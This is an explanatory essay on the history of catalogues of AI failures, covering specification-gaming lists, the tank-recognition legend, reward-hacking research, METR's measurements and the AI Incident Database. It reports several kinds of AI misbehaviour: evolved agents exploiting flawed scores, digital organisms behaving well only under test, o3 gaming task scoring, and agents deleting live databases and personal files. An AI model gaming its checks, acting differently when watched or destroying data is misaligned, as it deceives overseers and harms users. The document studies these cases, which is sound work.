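Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how high above the ground their initially lowest block rose. Evolution produced a long pole with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air. Either score would have measured jumping reasonably well for the kind of creature he had in mind.

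A program for repairing software found similar shortcuts. When given a faulty sorting program to fix, it made the program return an empty list, which passed because the tests checked only whether the output was in order. In another experiment, one candidate fix deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the flawed test then gave every candidate a perfect score.

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a system for braking aircraft on the deck of a carrier. The system soon produced nearly perfect results by applying a force so large that the number rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. The same kind of overflow had caused the Therac-25 to skip its turntable check.

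An experiment by Charles Ofria bears on MIRI's warning about systems that behave well only while people are checking them. Ofria wanted to keep the digital organisms he was studying from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, he measured the mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while, then rose. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them.

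Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying, but only some of the time, so some of them passed the test and copied themselves faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent as the experiment ran. Selection alone was enough to make the organisms look harmless during the test, without any understanding of it or intent to deceive. Ofria found out only because he was also measuring them outside the test.

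Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their stories that surprises are common in digital evolution. That may be true, but a call for surprising stories cannot show it, because nobody sends in the experiments that went as planned. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often surprises occur. They also say the collection was needed because papers usually report only the final, successful experiment, so the failures survive mainly as jokes in talks and laboratories.

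### Krakovna's master list

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, combined several overlapping lists in a spreadsheet, which she announced in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She drew on Lehman's collection, thanked Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others for examples, and invited anyone to submit more through a form. The list grew from 30 examples to about 60 by April 2020. In his own follow-up, *The many ways AIs behave badly*, Armstrong directed readers to her list.

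Krakovna's test for inclusion was stricter than Armstrong's. A case had to satisfy the stated objective literally while defeating the designer's purpose, and she wanted "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". AI Impacts' *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions* is looser and accepts unexpected solutions whether they come from a badly specified goal or from successful optimisation.

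She checked that each submission fitted her definition and tidied up the summaries. When the list had about 50 entries, she estimated that she had spent ten hours on it, which would not have been enough to repeat the experiments. But the spreadsheet has separate columns for the original source and for where she found the example. The entry on landing aircraft, for instance, cites Feldt's 1998 paper and credits Lehman's collection, so a reader who doubts the summary can check Feldt's own account.

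Krakovna found the list's length useful in arguments. When she described a single case, people often replied that the designer could just close the loophole. They were less confident of this after seeing 50 cases. The list also appealed to people outside research. Kotaku, a video games site, covered it alongside a program by Tom Murphy that tried to score points in Tetris by dropping pieces at random as fast as it could.

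### The neural network that was supposed to find tanks

The most famous story of this kind may never have happened. In a common version, the US Army trains a neural network to recognise tanks hidden among trees. The network does well in the first tests, then fails on new photographs. It had learned to recognise the weather, because the original pictures with tanks were all taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker repeat a short version, in which the network learns the backgrounds, without mentioning any doubt that it happened.

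In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen collected versions of the story from several decades. The versions differ on when it happened, whose tanks they were, and whether the network had picked up clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. None can be traced to a report of the experiment. In 1994 a contributor to Neumann's RISKS forum asked whether anyone knew if the story was true. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman considered a well-known set of military photographs as a possible source, but ruled it out because the story was already in print in 1992.

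The 1992 version comes from an article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in a book that year and left that word out.

In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford built a system to find tanks in aerial photographs, and it worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. About fifty years later, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled that he had stood up at a talk on such a system and suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones.

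Branwen found no sign that anyone confirmed this. Kanal's group had studied a way to process photographs to remove differences in overall brightness. Branwen thinks people retold Fredkin's question as a discovery, and that the secrecy kept Kanal's group from publishing anything to correct them. This guess is plausible, but it depends partly on Fredkin's memory, and nobody can rule out that an army laboratory made the mistake.

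The tank story's history shows why frequent repetition is weak evidence that an anecdote is true. Dozens of tellings may go back to one remark, and people check a story less carefully when they already accept its lesson. Neil Fraser, who published a detailed version in 1998, wrote that the story might be apocryphal but that this didn't really matter. It does matter in a catalogue, because readers want to know how a failure came about and how people caught it, and the story's tellers seem to have made up those details.

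A real experiment can also be retold as a false anecdote. In 2016, researchers deliberately trained a program to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people could spot what was wrong with it. A year later, an article described the program as a network that had accidentally learned the wrong thing.

Even the boat race has changed in the retelling. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), written for teaching, calls CoastRunners an Atari game, although OpenAI's screenshot shows a web game. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of real-world harms, lists the race as *Incident 65* and alleges that OpenAI's system harmed OpenAI. A preview copy of that entry describes the boat as a plane that "flew circles around an island". These mistakes do little damage because anyone can correct them by reading OpenAI's post, whereas nobody can correct a version of the tank story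 in that way.

The problem in the tank story is biased data, not a badly written goal. Branwen cites a 2011 study of the same problem by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, in which a program trained to recognise cars in one collection of photographs scored 57 percent on that collection and 36 percent on another. The drop was large, but the program had still learned something about cars. Branwen argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger by suggesting that a network trained on biased pictures will be useless on any others.

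### What later research took from the lists

Krakovna said that the examples helped her distinguish two problems. In reward gaming, the designer has chosen the wrong reward function, as with the boat. In reward tampering, the function is implemented badly or the agent can interfere with it. Her example was an agent that played the Atari game Q\*bert and found a bug worth millions of points.

She added that nobody yet had a real example of an agent taking control of the channel that delivers its reward. Eurisko arguably came close in the 1980s, when one of its heuristics rewrote the records that determined which heuristics got credit.

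*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Joar Skalse, David Krueger and two others, opens with the boat race and cites OpenAI's post. It then gives reward hacking a mathematical definition. Let *J*(*π*) be the true reward that an agent can expect if it follows a policy *π*, a rule for choosing actions, and let *J*ₚ(*π*) be the reward it can expect from the proxy that its designers actually wrote down. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies *π* and *π*′ for which

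*J*ₚ(*π*′) > *J*ₚ(*π*) but *J*(*π*′) < *J*(*π*)

In CoastRunners, *π* would be racing to the finish and *π*′ circling the lagoon. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may follow any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, almost every proxy is hackable. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when either reward is the same for every policy. The theorem shows that a worse policy with a higher proxy score exists, but not that an agent will find it.

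Test environments are harder to trace to the lists. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduced a set of small simulated worlds for testing agents, including one for reward gaming. In each world, the agent receives a reward but never sees a separate performance score, so a high reward with a low performance score reveals gaming. Krakovna co-wrote the paper, but it came out five months before her list, so it cannot have drawn on that list. Armstrong's thread was already public, but that alone does not show that it influenced the design.

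Some posts about language models link to Krakovna's list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, including one from March 2025 on models that behave like runaway optimisers in simple simulations and one from July 2026 on whether open-source models will give the maximum electric shock in a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. People studying language models therefore still use the list as a reference, but the links don't show that it gave them the idea for their experiments.

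### Measuring how often models cheat

A list can show that a behaviour is possible, but measuring how often it happens also requires counting the attempts in which the system did not cheat. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published such counts in June 2025. OpenAI's o3 model gamed the scoring in 0.7 percent of its attempts at one set of mostly software tasks, and in 30.4 percent at a smaller set of AI research tasks. METR suggested that the gap was partly because the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. The rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model, and neither figure predicts how often o3 would cheat in ordinary use.

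Cheating also makes it harder to measure what models can do. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

The estimated horizon is longer if cheated tasks count as successes than if they count as failures. The difference can be very large because METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve falls to 50 percent. If counting cheated tasks as successes keeps the success rate above 50 percent even on the longest tasks, METR can only extrapolate the horizon beyond them.

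## The AI Incident Database, 2018–2022

Specification gaming lists mostly cover experiments, few of which hurt anyone. Between about 2018 and 2020, several people separately kept lists of AI systems that had caused trouble in public use. Sean McGregor, a machine learning engineer at the chip start-up Syntiant, thought a single searchable collection would be more useful. In November 2020 he launched the AI Incident Database through the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. Some of its first entries came from the people who had kept the earlier lists.

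### Five personal lists

David Dao started *Awful AI* in about 2018 to track "current scary usages of AI", and hoped the list would lead people to develop technology that prevents harm. He was a doctoral student in Zurich and Berkeley when he talked about it on the radio, in Gallagher's *Some Awful AI with David Dao*. The current version has three cases from Yampolskiy's timeline: the chatbot Tay, the gorilla labels and the program that predicts reoffending. It also has entries that are not events, such as the surveillance company Palantir and the technique of recognising people by how they walk.

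Roman Lutz, who worked at Microsoft, started his list in November 2019. According to the copy on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, he wrote it for engineers and others deciding how to build a system or whether to build one. Most of its headings concern fairness in areas such as lending, hiring, jury selection and dating, and it has only two links about self-driving cars.

Patrick Hall, of the law firm BNH.ai, kept an "AI Incident Tracker" inside a much longer list of resources for making machine learning easier to understand. He called the longer list "probably biased and incomplete". Catherine Olsson, who had worked at Google Brain, tweeted about her own list in 2019. Charlie Pownall, who worked in reputation management, began collecting incidents and controversies the same year. The five lists were not entirely independent, since Hall's linked to both Dao's and Lutz's.

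McGregor called such efforts admirable and named all of these people except Dao. He complained that readers had to page through links to find a relevant case, that the lists were not comprehensive archives, and that each reflected one person's view. None of the lists gave failures permanent numbers, as CVE does for security flaws, or let people search the full text of the reports, as the NTSB does for air accidents.

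The first complaint is a little unfair to Lutz, because someone designing a hiring program could go straight to his heading on hiring. His "Translations" heading illustrates the second complaint. It had a single link, about gender bias in Google Translate, so a company about to release a translation feature would not have learned from it that a man was arrested in 2017 after software translated his "good morning" post as "attack them".

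### From two people's links to 77 incidents

According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, Yampolskiy and Olsson assembled the first set of links. McGregor thanks them before any other contributor. Partnership on AI's launch announcement, *When AI Systems Fail*, names them, along with Hall and Pownall, among the people who gave their informal lists to the project. The database credits each incident to the first person who submitted a report on it. It credits incident 1 to Yampolskiy and incidents 3 and 36 to Olsson.

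Sam Yoon, a research assistant working for the Partnership on AI, turned the links into a collection:

1. Yoon took key words from the links and used them in a series of Google searches.
2. Yoon opened the results that looked relevant on the first three pages and read them for good information about the event.
3. Relevant articles went into the collection, along with any other incidents that turned up during the search.
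4. Yoon left out results that were hypothetical or academic, or in which nobody came to real harm.

This method quickly finds more articles about known failures but is poor at finding new kinds of failure, because the key words came from the old ones. An incident unlike anything on Yampolskiy's or Olsson's lists could enter the collection only if Yoon happened upon it. Yampolskiy's and Olsson's choices therefore affected much more of the collection than the links they supplied.

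The method also missed anything that journalists and researchers had not written about. No law required companies to report AI failures, so a company that quietly fixed a fault or settled privately with the victim would leave nothing for Yoon to find. The database's maintainers accept this and describe its contents as "public incidents". Stopping after three pages of results probably also favoured well-publicised cases.

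*The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) identified two more biases in the database. It was only in English, and most contributors came from the English-speaking world. Much of the original data came from people who worked at the Partnership's member organisations. McGregor thought this was a major reason why Google, Facebook, Amazon, OpenAI, YouTube and Microsoft were among the companies with the most incidents. He may be right, but most of these companies also have huge numbers of users and attract a lot of press attention, either of which would also raise their incident counts.

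At launch, McGregor told The Batch, for its article *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*, that the database held 1,174 articles about 77 incidents, or about 15 articles per incident. Publicity more often cited the number of articles. The Partnership on AI later described the collection as "more than 1,000 reports of AI failures", which a hurried reader could mistake for more than 1,000 failures.

### How much of the 2016 timeline got in

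The papers and announcements from the launch mention eight of the early incidents:

- YouTube Kids recommended unsuitable videos to children.
- Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed.
- A system in China shamed a woman for jaywalking after it saw her picture on the side of a bus.
- Software mistranslated the "good morning" post.
- Trading software caused the market crash of 2010.
- A self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018.
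- Face recognition led to an innocent person's arrest.
- A recruiting program was biased against women.

The market crash is in Yampolskiy's timeline. The YouTube Kids case is probably his 2015 entry about a content filter that let adult material through, especially as the database credits him with it. The other six happened or came to light after he published the timeline in October 2016.

Williams and Yampolskiy's review of the first 92 incidents adds two matches. They mention video game characters that exploited a bug to overpower players, which must be the superweapons entry, and software that people manipulated into producing hate speech, which sounds like Tay. That makes four matches among the timeline's sixteen entries, two clear and two probable.

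The full overlap is probably larger, but Yoon's rules limit it. Five of the timeline's sixteen entries should have failed them because they were academic or harmless: the General Problem Solver, the discovery program that cheated, the networks that saw objects in noise, the assistant that called its user Ambulance, and the lost game of Go. If they did, at most eleven of the 77 incidents at launch, or one in seven, could have matched the timeline. But the rules were not applied very strictly, since incident 65 is OpenAI's boat race, an experiment that harmed nobody.

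Most of the database therefore did not come from the 2016 timeline. Yampolskiy could still have supplied many more of the links, because he and Scott had collected dozens of later failures by 2019. Nobody has published how many of the first links came from him rather than from Olsson.

Yampolskiy had less influence on how the database works. McGregor modelled it on aviation records and CVE, and did not adopt the codes that Scott and Yampolskiy had devised the year before for classifying failures. He cited Yampolskiy as an example of a researcher who studies past failures and could use such a tool.

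### Many reports under one number

Each incident has a number, and editors attach every report about it to that number. Incident 3, the Boeing crashes, had 18 reports when McGregor wrote his paper. He gave three reasons for collecting so many.

People often disagree about what happened in an incident. Some blamed the Boeing crashes mainly on the aircraft's technology and others on human factors, and readers can compare their accounts in the database. McGregor also wanted to use the number of reports as a rough measure of interest. He thought heavily reported incidents were usually "more damaging, more sensational, or both". The measure can't distinguish damaging incidents from sensational ones, so a comic failure by a famous company may rank above a serious one by a small firm.

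His third reason was to make searching easier. One journalist may write "face recognition", while another writes "biometric matching". The more articles the database has about an incident, the more likely one of them contains the word a user searches for.

The database stores copies of the articles, and its search covers their full text. Results update with every keystroke, and users can narrow them by publication, author, date or incident number. When McGregor searched for "translate", he got 40 reports, including those on the "good morning" arrest. A search for "policing" found 14 separate incidents. The search also returns articles that mention a word only in passing, so someone has to read the results before counting them.

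McGregor hoped researchers would use such searches to track the rate of police incidents over time. But as with Yampolskiy's timeline, a rise could come from wider use or more press coverage.

### Why there was no official classification

The Partnership on AI gets its money from technology companies, but its board is split between those companies and civil society groups. In the preprint of his paper, McGregor describes how hard it was for the members to agree. In 2018 Google announced a dataset and a competition intended to reduce bias in programs that classify images. One of the Partnership's working groups considered endorsing them but could not, because members disagreed about whether anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people at all.

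With an official classification of incidents, members would have had this argument again over almost every entry. One member might say that a face recognition system that fails on dark-skinned people has a technical fault that engineers should fix. Another might say that the harm lies in using face recognition on the public, and that a more accurate system would do more harm. They could still agree that an article about the system existed and when it was published.

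McGregor therefore separated facts from judgements. Every report has a title, source, author, submitter and date. On top of these, any organisation can build a taxonomy under its own name, without having to reconcile it with anyone else's. In his mock-up, a campaigning group tags incidents for racial bias and a business consultancy tags them by industry. A user can then combine the two to look for biased systems in policing. McGregor expected the taxonomies to "compete for mindshare". He took the idea from CVE, which leaves severity ratings to others.

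This avoided a deadlock, but it means that a question such as how many incidents involved discrimination has no single answer, because each taxonomy may give a different one. The database also still relied on judgement, because somebody had to decide which events were incidents.

At first, McGregor left incidents without titles because he thought descriptions would change as people learned more, and that companies and non-profits would struggle to agree on the wording. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, now ask for a short title and a neutral description of about 500 characters, with words such as "allegedly" where the facts are in dispute. The change is sensible, since few people could remember an incident by its number. But it means the editors write a summary of each event themselves, which the original design was meant to avoid.

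### What a product manager would do with incident 1

The YouTube Kids case was McGregor's main example of how the database should prevent harm. He described a product manager planning a system that recommends videos or other material to children. Product managers decide what a product must do before engineers build it, so they can learn about past mistakes while the design is still easy to change.

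She searches the database and finds incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate content. She learns from the reports that a service labelled for children can still show them unsuitable material. She then adds requirements to her plan for the technology, moderation (such as who checks the content) and marketing (such as what the company promises parents).

Linking to an incident also gives her something to show colleagues who want to release the product quickly. McGregor thought that once someone has listed the bad outcomes and shared them, "it becomes impossible to proceed in ignorance of harms". A company can still release the product, but it can no longer say that nobody could have foreseen the problem. Scott and Yampolskiy's distinction between accidental and negligent failures depends on whether the problem was foreseeable.

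The example is invented, and McGregor did not name a manager who had used the database this way. It also assumes that the manager would think to look. She would have little reason to search for unsuitable videos unless she already worried about them, in which case she may need the database least. Browsing by type of product would help a manager who had never thought of the problem more than searching by type of harm.

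Some failures have no complete fix. In another of McGregor's examples, a risk officer at a social network finds the "good morning" arrest in the database and learns that engineers could not reliably prevent such mistranslations. She can still reduce the risk, for example by having the site clearly label the text as a machine translation. A label might have prevented the arrest if it had made the police check the original.

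### Caused, nearly caused or alleged

In his paper, McGregor counted an event as an AI incident if AI had done harm outside the laboratory or had come very close to doing so. Unlike Yampolskiy's rule of "intended intelligence", this definition does not require the system to have failed at its task, so a recommendation program that does what its makers want can still cause an incident. A program that loses a board game does not qualify, because it harms nobody.

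According to The Batch, McGregor used "AI" broadly enough to include programs that follow fixed rules, such as the flight control system that contributed to the Boeing crashes. Computer scientists and philosophers have never agreed on what counts as intelligence. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains that the editors therefore accept or reject reports by a set of rules that grows with new cases, much as case law does, rather than by one fixed definition. Zachary Arnold, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), helped write the first criteria.

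By November 2022 the review queue held a backlog of submissions that failed these criteria but still showed where AI might do harm. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed recording them separately. Atherton and McGregor's guide now gives these definitions:

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated | A translation error leads to an arrest |
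| Issue | An alleged harm or near harm by an AI system that has yet to happen or be detected | Researchers show that a translation program often turns greetings into threats |
| Variant | A separate incident with the same system, and with very similar causes and harms | The same program's error leads to the arrest of someone else |

The examples are illustrations. Issues make the database a little more like CVE's register of weaknesses.

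The main definition has also changed. In 2020 it required the system to have caused harm or nearly caused it, but now an allegation of harm or near harm is enough, and the system only has to be "implicated". Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If not, they can include the event even if a person or company was mostly to blame.

The new wording more accurately reflects what editors can know from news articles. In 2020, The Batch expressed hope that vetting would ensure the reports described "genuine problems". The editors check that a report fits the rules, but they do not investigate whether it is true. The database has nobody who could conduct an investigation like the NTSB's into the Uber crash, which took more than a year and a half.

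The guide also defines near harm more narrowly than aviation does. Editors count a case where a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one where the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked as intended. US aviation rules require operators to report some events in which a safeguard worked, such as a collision alarm that the pilot had to obey. Those reports show how often the last safeguard was needed, and the database has few comparable records.

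### The first complete taxonomy

On 8 July 2021 McGregor announced the first taxonomy to cover every incident in the database. CSET had designed it, and a changing group of Georgetown students filled it in. Its many fields include who was responsible for the system, whether it caused harm or only nearly did, and whether the outcome was intended.

The AI Incident Database gives the results for 100 incidents. The students recorded harm in 41 and a near miss in 15, and could not tell which had occurred in the other 44. They classified 72 as accidents and 4 as deliberate or expected, and found the intent unclear in the other 24.

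In almost half the cases, careful readers could not tell from the news stories whether anyone had been harmed. Relying on the press probably also explains the small number of near misses, because an AI system that almost hurts someone rarely makes the news.

Different taxonomies can also give quite different results. Williams and Yampolskiy found some malicious intent in eight of 92 incidents, while the students called only four incidents deliberate or expected in a slightly larger set. The two groups asked slightly different questions, and McGregor's design lets readers see both sets of answers.

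In 2022 Nikiforos Pittaras and McGregor published a second taxonomy, which classifies the causes of failures. According to *関連研究*, the Japanese version of the AI Incident Database's related work page, they aimed to reduce uncertainty about causes when analysts have only public reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), by Kevin Paeth and four others, treats this kind of classification as essential, because a collection is "only as useful for preventing incident recurrence as its metadata".

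### The Responsible AI Collaborative

McGregor had hoped the database would pass from a small team to the community that used it. The Partnership on AI was still running it in July 2021. By November 2022 McGregor was writing on behalf of the Responsible AI Collaborative, an organisation set up to run the database, so the Collaborative probably took over between those dates.

The Collaborative maintains the data. The Digital Safety Research Institute later took over development of the software, according to its *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists three voting board members, including Patrick Hall, who had kept one of the personal lists. McGregor is executive director but has no vote. The page also credits Lutz, Olsson and Yampolskiy with contributing large numbers of incidents.

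The database has grown about twentyfold since its launch. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. The database credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 incidents, more than half of the collection, and anonymous contributors come next with 156. McGregor had criticised the personal lists for reflecting individual viewpoints, and had put a leaderboard on the site to encourage volunteers. The written rules and competing taxonomies limit how much one editor's views can affect the collection, but the database still depends heavily on Atherton's work, much as the RISKS forum depended on Neumann's.

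### Pownall's wider repository

Pownall contributed to the new database but also continued his own collection, which became the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC). Jeremy Singer-Vine wrote that it had more than 1,000 entries, in a description that beSpacific reposted in *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*. The entries are in a spreadsheet with columns for type, year, country, sector, operator and purpose, and links to longer descriptions.

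AIAAIC has a wider scope than McGregor's database because it includes controversies in which no one was harmed. It also covers systems, such as the language model GPT-4, and datasets, such as Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs for testing face recognition. McGregor's database would not list a dataset as an incident, because a dataset is not an event, but it might include one as an issue or as part of the explanation for a wrongful arrest.

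Pownall's approach is better for learning what people object to about AI. It can record a dispute over a dataset years before anyone traces an injury to it. But controversy depends on publicity even more than reported harm does, and a system can be controversial without being dangerous. The sizes of the two collections are also a poor guide to which is more complete, because an AIAAIC entry may be an event, a product or a set of photographs.

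## What researchers have learned from incident databases

By mid-November 2026, the newest entry in the AI Incident Database was incident 1828. In May, McGregor gave a talk called *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), presumably named after the number of reports collected by then. He had built the database to help engineers and product managers avoid repeating past mistakes. Researchers who have studied the database have learned more about who gets hurt and who is held responsible than about why the systems failed.

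### Who answers for the harm

Richards, Benn and Zilka accept in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that the database falls short of McGregor's original aim, because news stories rarely contain enough technical detail for a developer to avoid the same fault. They studied how companies, victims and officials behaved after incidents, which the stories do describe.

In March 2025 they downloaded 962 incidents with 4,743 reports. Two of them sorted the incidents into eight overlapping groups of victims and checked each other's labels. The most common group, in 39 percent of incidents, was the public, meaning people doing things they cannot opt out of, such as walking down a street or crossing a border. Users came next with 35 percent, then vulnerable people with 34 percent. In almost 45 percent of incidents, the same organisation had developed the system and put it into use. When that organisation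 was a large technology company, the victims usually included its users. The 174 incidents of this kind include 41 Tesla crashes.

In 2023 the database's editors began tagging reports in which a developer or deployer publicly acknowledged an incident. They hoped companies would explain what had gone wrong, as many do after a computer security breach. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues read all 638 reports on those incidents and found that 97 percent of the tagged reports did not fit the editors' definition of the tag.

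That leaves about five official responses. Two were about failures in Yampolskiy's 2016 timeline. Microsoft published a blog post about Tay, and a "Field Incident Report" covered the patrol robot that ran into a child. According to Richards and colleagues, the companies that responded promised to improve but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

Some of the other tagged reports quoted companies answering journalists, often by blaming someone else. The publisher of Sports Illustrated said a supplier had assured it that people wrote the disputed articles. The developer of a program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, said hospitals could adjust the program themselves. Many tagged reports did not come from a responsible company. After students at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates, editors tagged 21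 reports, which covered parents, the school, the police and legislators.

Richards and colleagues conclude that knowing who is responsible does not lead to more accountability. One organisation both built and ran the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. Cases in which nobody knows who built or ran the system, most of which involve deepfakes, make up 9.4 percent of all incidents but 29 percent of those with a response.

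The tags are too mixed to support this conclusion well, because they count both campaigns by parents and responses from companies. The deepfake cases score highly because of the campaigns. The comparison shows that some incidents with no known culprit cause a public outcry, but it does not show whether identifying a company makes it more accountable.

The researchers also suggest, more tentatively, that organisations harmed by AI systems get better responses than individual users do. Microsoft published only a blog post after Tay insulted people on Twitter, but opened an official investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. The pattern may be real, but two cases are not enough to establish it.

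Their study also undermines McGregor's idea of using the number of reports on an incident to gauge public interest. The number ranged from 1 to 58, but often a single prolific contributor had submitted most of the reports on an incident. One such contributor said they stopped searching when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

### Deciding what counts as one event

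To count incidents, researchers first have to work out which reports describe the same one. For example, after a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse, one headline about the accident reported that 54 workers had been treated and another that 24 had gone to hospital.

Russo and colleagues tested software that could help editors with this. It turns the text of a report into a list of numbers, **a**, that represents its meaning, and does the same for each known incident, **b**. It then measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

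similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The top line multiplies the lists together number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line corrects for their lengths. A score near 1 means the texts are very similar. The software ranks all known incidents by this score, and an editor checks those at the top.

Russo and colleagues used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, and set aside 475 reports for the final test. Models that compared meanings did better than methods that looked for shared words. Giving the models the full description as well as the title raised ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points on average. Performance also kept rising as the researchers added training data.

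The paper describes the existing matching as manual, which is only partly true. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database announced that its editors were already using a neural network to check whether a submission was about a known incident. The test was also easier than an editor's job in one respect, because every report in the data belonged to some incident and there was always a correct match to find. An editor also has to recognise when a report is about a new incident.

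Software also cannot determine what should count as one incident. Atherton helped review more than 750 incidents for *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, and entries added since then show how difficult this can be. Waymo's driverless cars reportedly passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, and Discord's moderation software reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. The bus violations are listed as one incident, and so are the bans. But two delivery robots' crashes into Chicago bus shelters, two days apart, are listed separately, as are two books from the same publisher with apparently invented citations.

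These choices are defensible, since the robots belonged to different companies. But they mean the total is not a count of failures, let alone of people harmed.

Other cases are ambiguous because of their content. Atherton writes that the database generally leaves out political satire made with AI. It does include synthetic media that makes real evidence hard to tell from manipulated evidence, especially when an institution spreads it. For this reason, the editors recorded an apparently altered photograph of an arrested protester that the White House had allegedly shared. Someone has to judge whether such a picture is satire, and people with different politics will often reach different answers.

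### What grew in 2026

Atherton publishes regular roundups of new entries. The database added 101 incident numbers between August and October 2025, then 108, 109 and 148 in the next three quarters. Editors had assigned another 210 by mid-November 2026. This increase does not necessarily mean that AI was causing harm at a faster rate.

The table compares the two most recent of these quarters, using Atherton's groups. He merged his groups for AI agents and cybersecurity in the later quarter, so the table combines them in the earlier one too.

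| Type of incident | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| Political misinformation and influence | 16 | 25 |
| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 10 | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Sexual images and harassment | 11 | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or bad advice | 9 | 11 |
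| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| Policing and other public-sector decisions | 7 | 8 |
| Gambling, pricing and employment | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 109 | 148 |

Three groups account for 29 of the 39 extra incidents, and changes in how incidents were collected explain much of the growth in all three. Atherton noticed reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election, then searched back through the local press to find earlier cases. Fourteen of the 25 political incidents came from Kosovo, and without them the political group would have shrunk from 16 to 11.

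The number of physical incidents more than doubled, but only four of the 18 are dated between May and July 2026. Thirteen happened earlier, including two from 2023, and one has no date. Of the 19 document errors, 11 are from before 2026. Many of these are court filings with invented citations, which editors can look for in batches.

Atherton himself warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched in that period, and that nobody should treat them as measures of how often harm occurs.

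The backlog shows that earlier counts were too low, and the present ones probably are too, but it does not show that harm has stayed constant. Editors did not number an incident from the 2020 Delhi election until around January 2026. When incidents are plotted by the date they happened, the latest year is likely to look quieter than it was until editors catch up.

The roundups are better evidence of what kinds of harm exist. In the winter of 2025–26, the most common story was about a faked video of a politician, celebrity or doctor that led people to a fraudulent investment or medicine. In one case, 5,000 Swedish investors reportedly lost 500 million kronor to such advertisements. Scams were also the largest group in both later roundups.

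Atherton noticed a newer cluster of incidents in early 2026, in which AI agents destroyed real files and servers during routine work. One reportedly deleted a company's live database while working on a test version, and another deleted 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop. A few well-described cases don't show how often agents destroy data, but they give a company enough reason not to let an agent delete its backups.

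### Why counts are not rates

Publications often treat the number of recorded incidents as a measure of frequency. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) begins by stating that incidents have occurred "with growing frequency". This is very likely true if it means that more incidents happen each year, but it does not follow that AI has become more dangerous to use.

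The figures in this example are hypothetical:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 10 million | 40 million |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Recorded incidents per million uses | 10 | 5 |

If incidents involving an AI system double while its use quadruples, the rate per use falls by half. Twice as many people may still be getting hurt, which matters to a government planning for hospitals or courts. Someone deciding whether to use the system cares more about the rate.

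As with Yampolskiy's timeline, the result also depends on what share of incidents the editors find. Suppose they found half in the first year and a quarter in the second. The real totals would then be 200 and 800, or 20 per million uses in both years, and the technology would not have become any safer.

The right denominator also depends on the harm. For Tesla crashes it might be miles driven with the driver-assistance system on, and for invented citations the number of court filings written with AI. It is less obvious for deepfake scams, because the total number of AI-generated videos is mostly irrelevant when few are fraudulent, and nobody knows how many fraudulent ones people see.

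The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors AI incidents through the news, reports that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using the share corrects for growing press interest in AI, but not for growing use of AI. If journalists write many more stories about AI investment, the share of stories about incidents falls even if AI is no safer.

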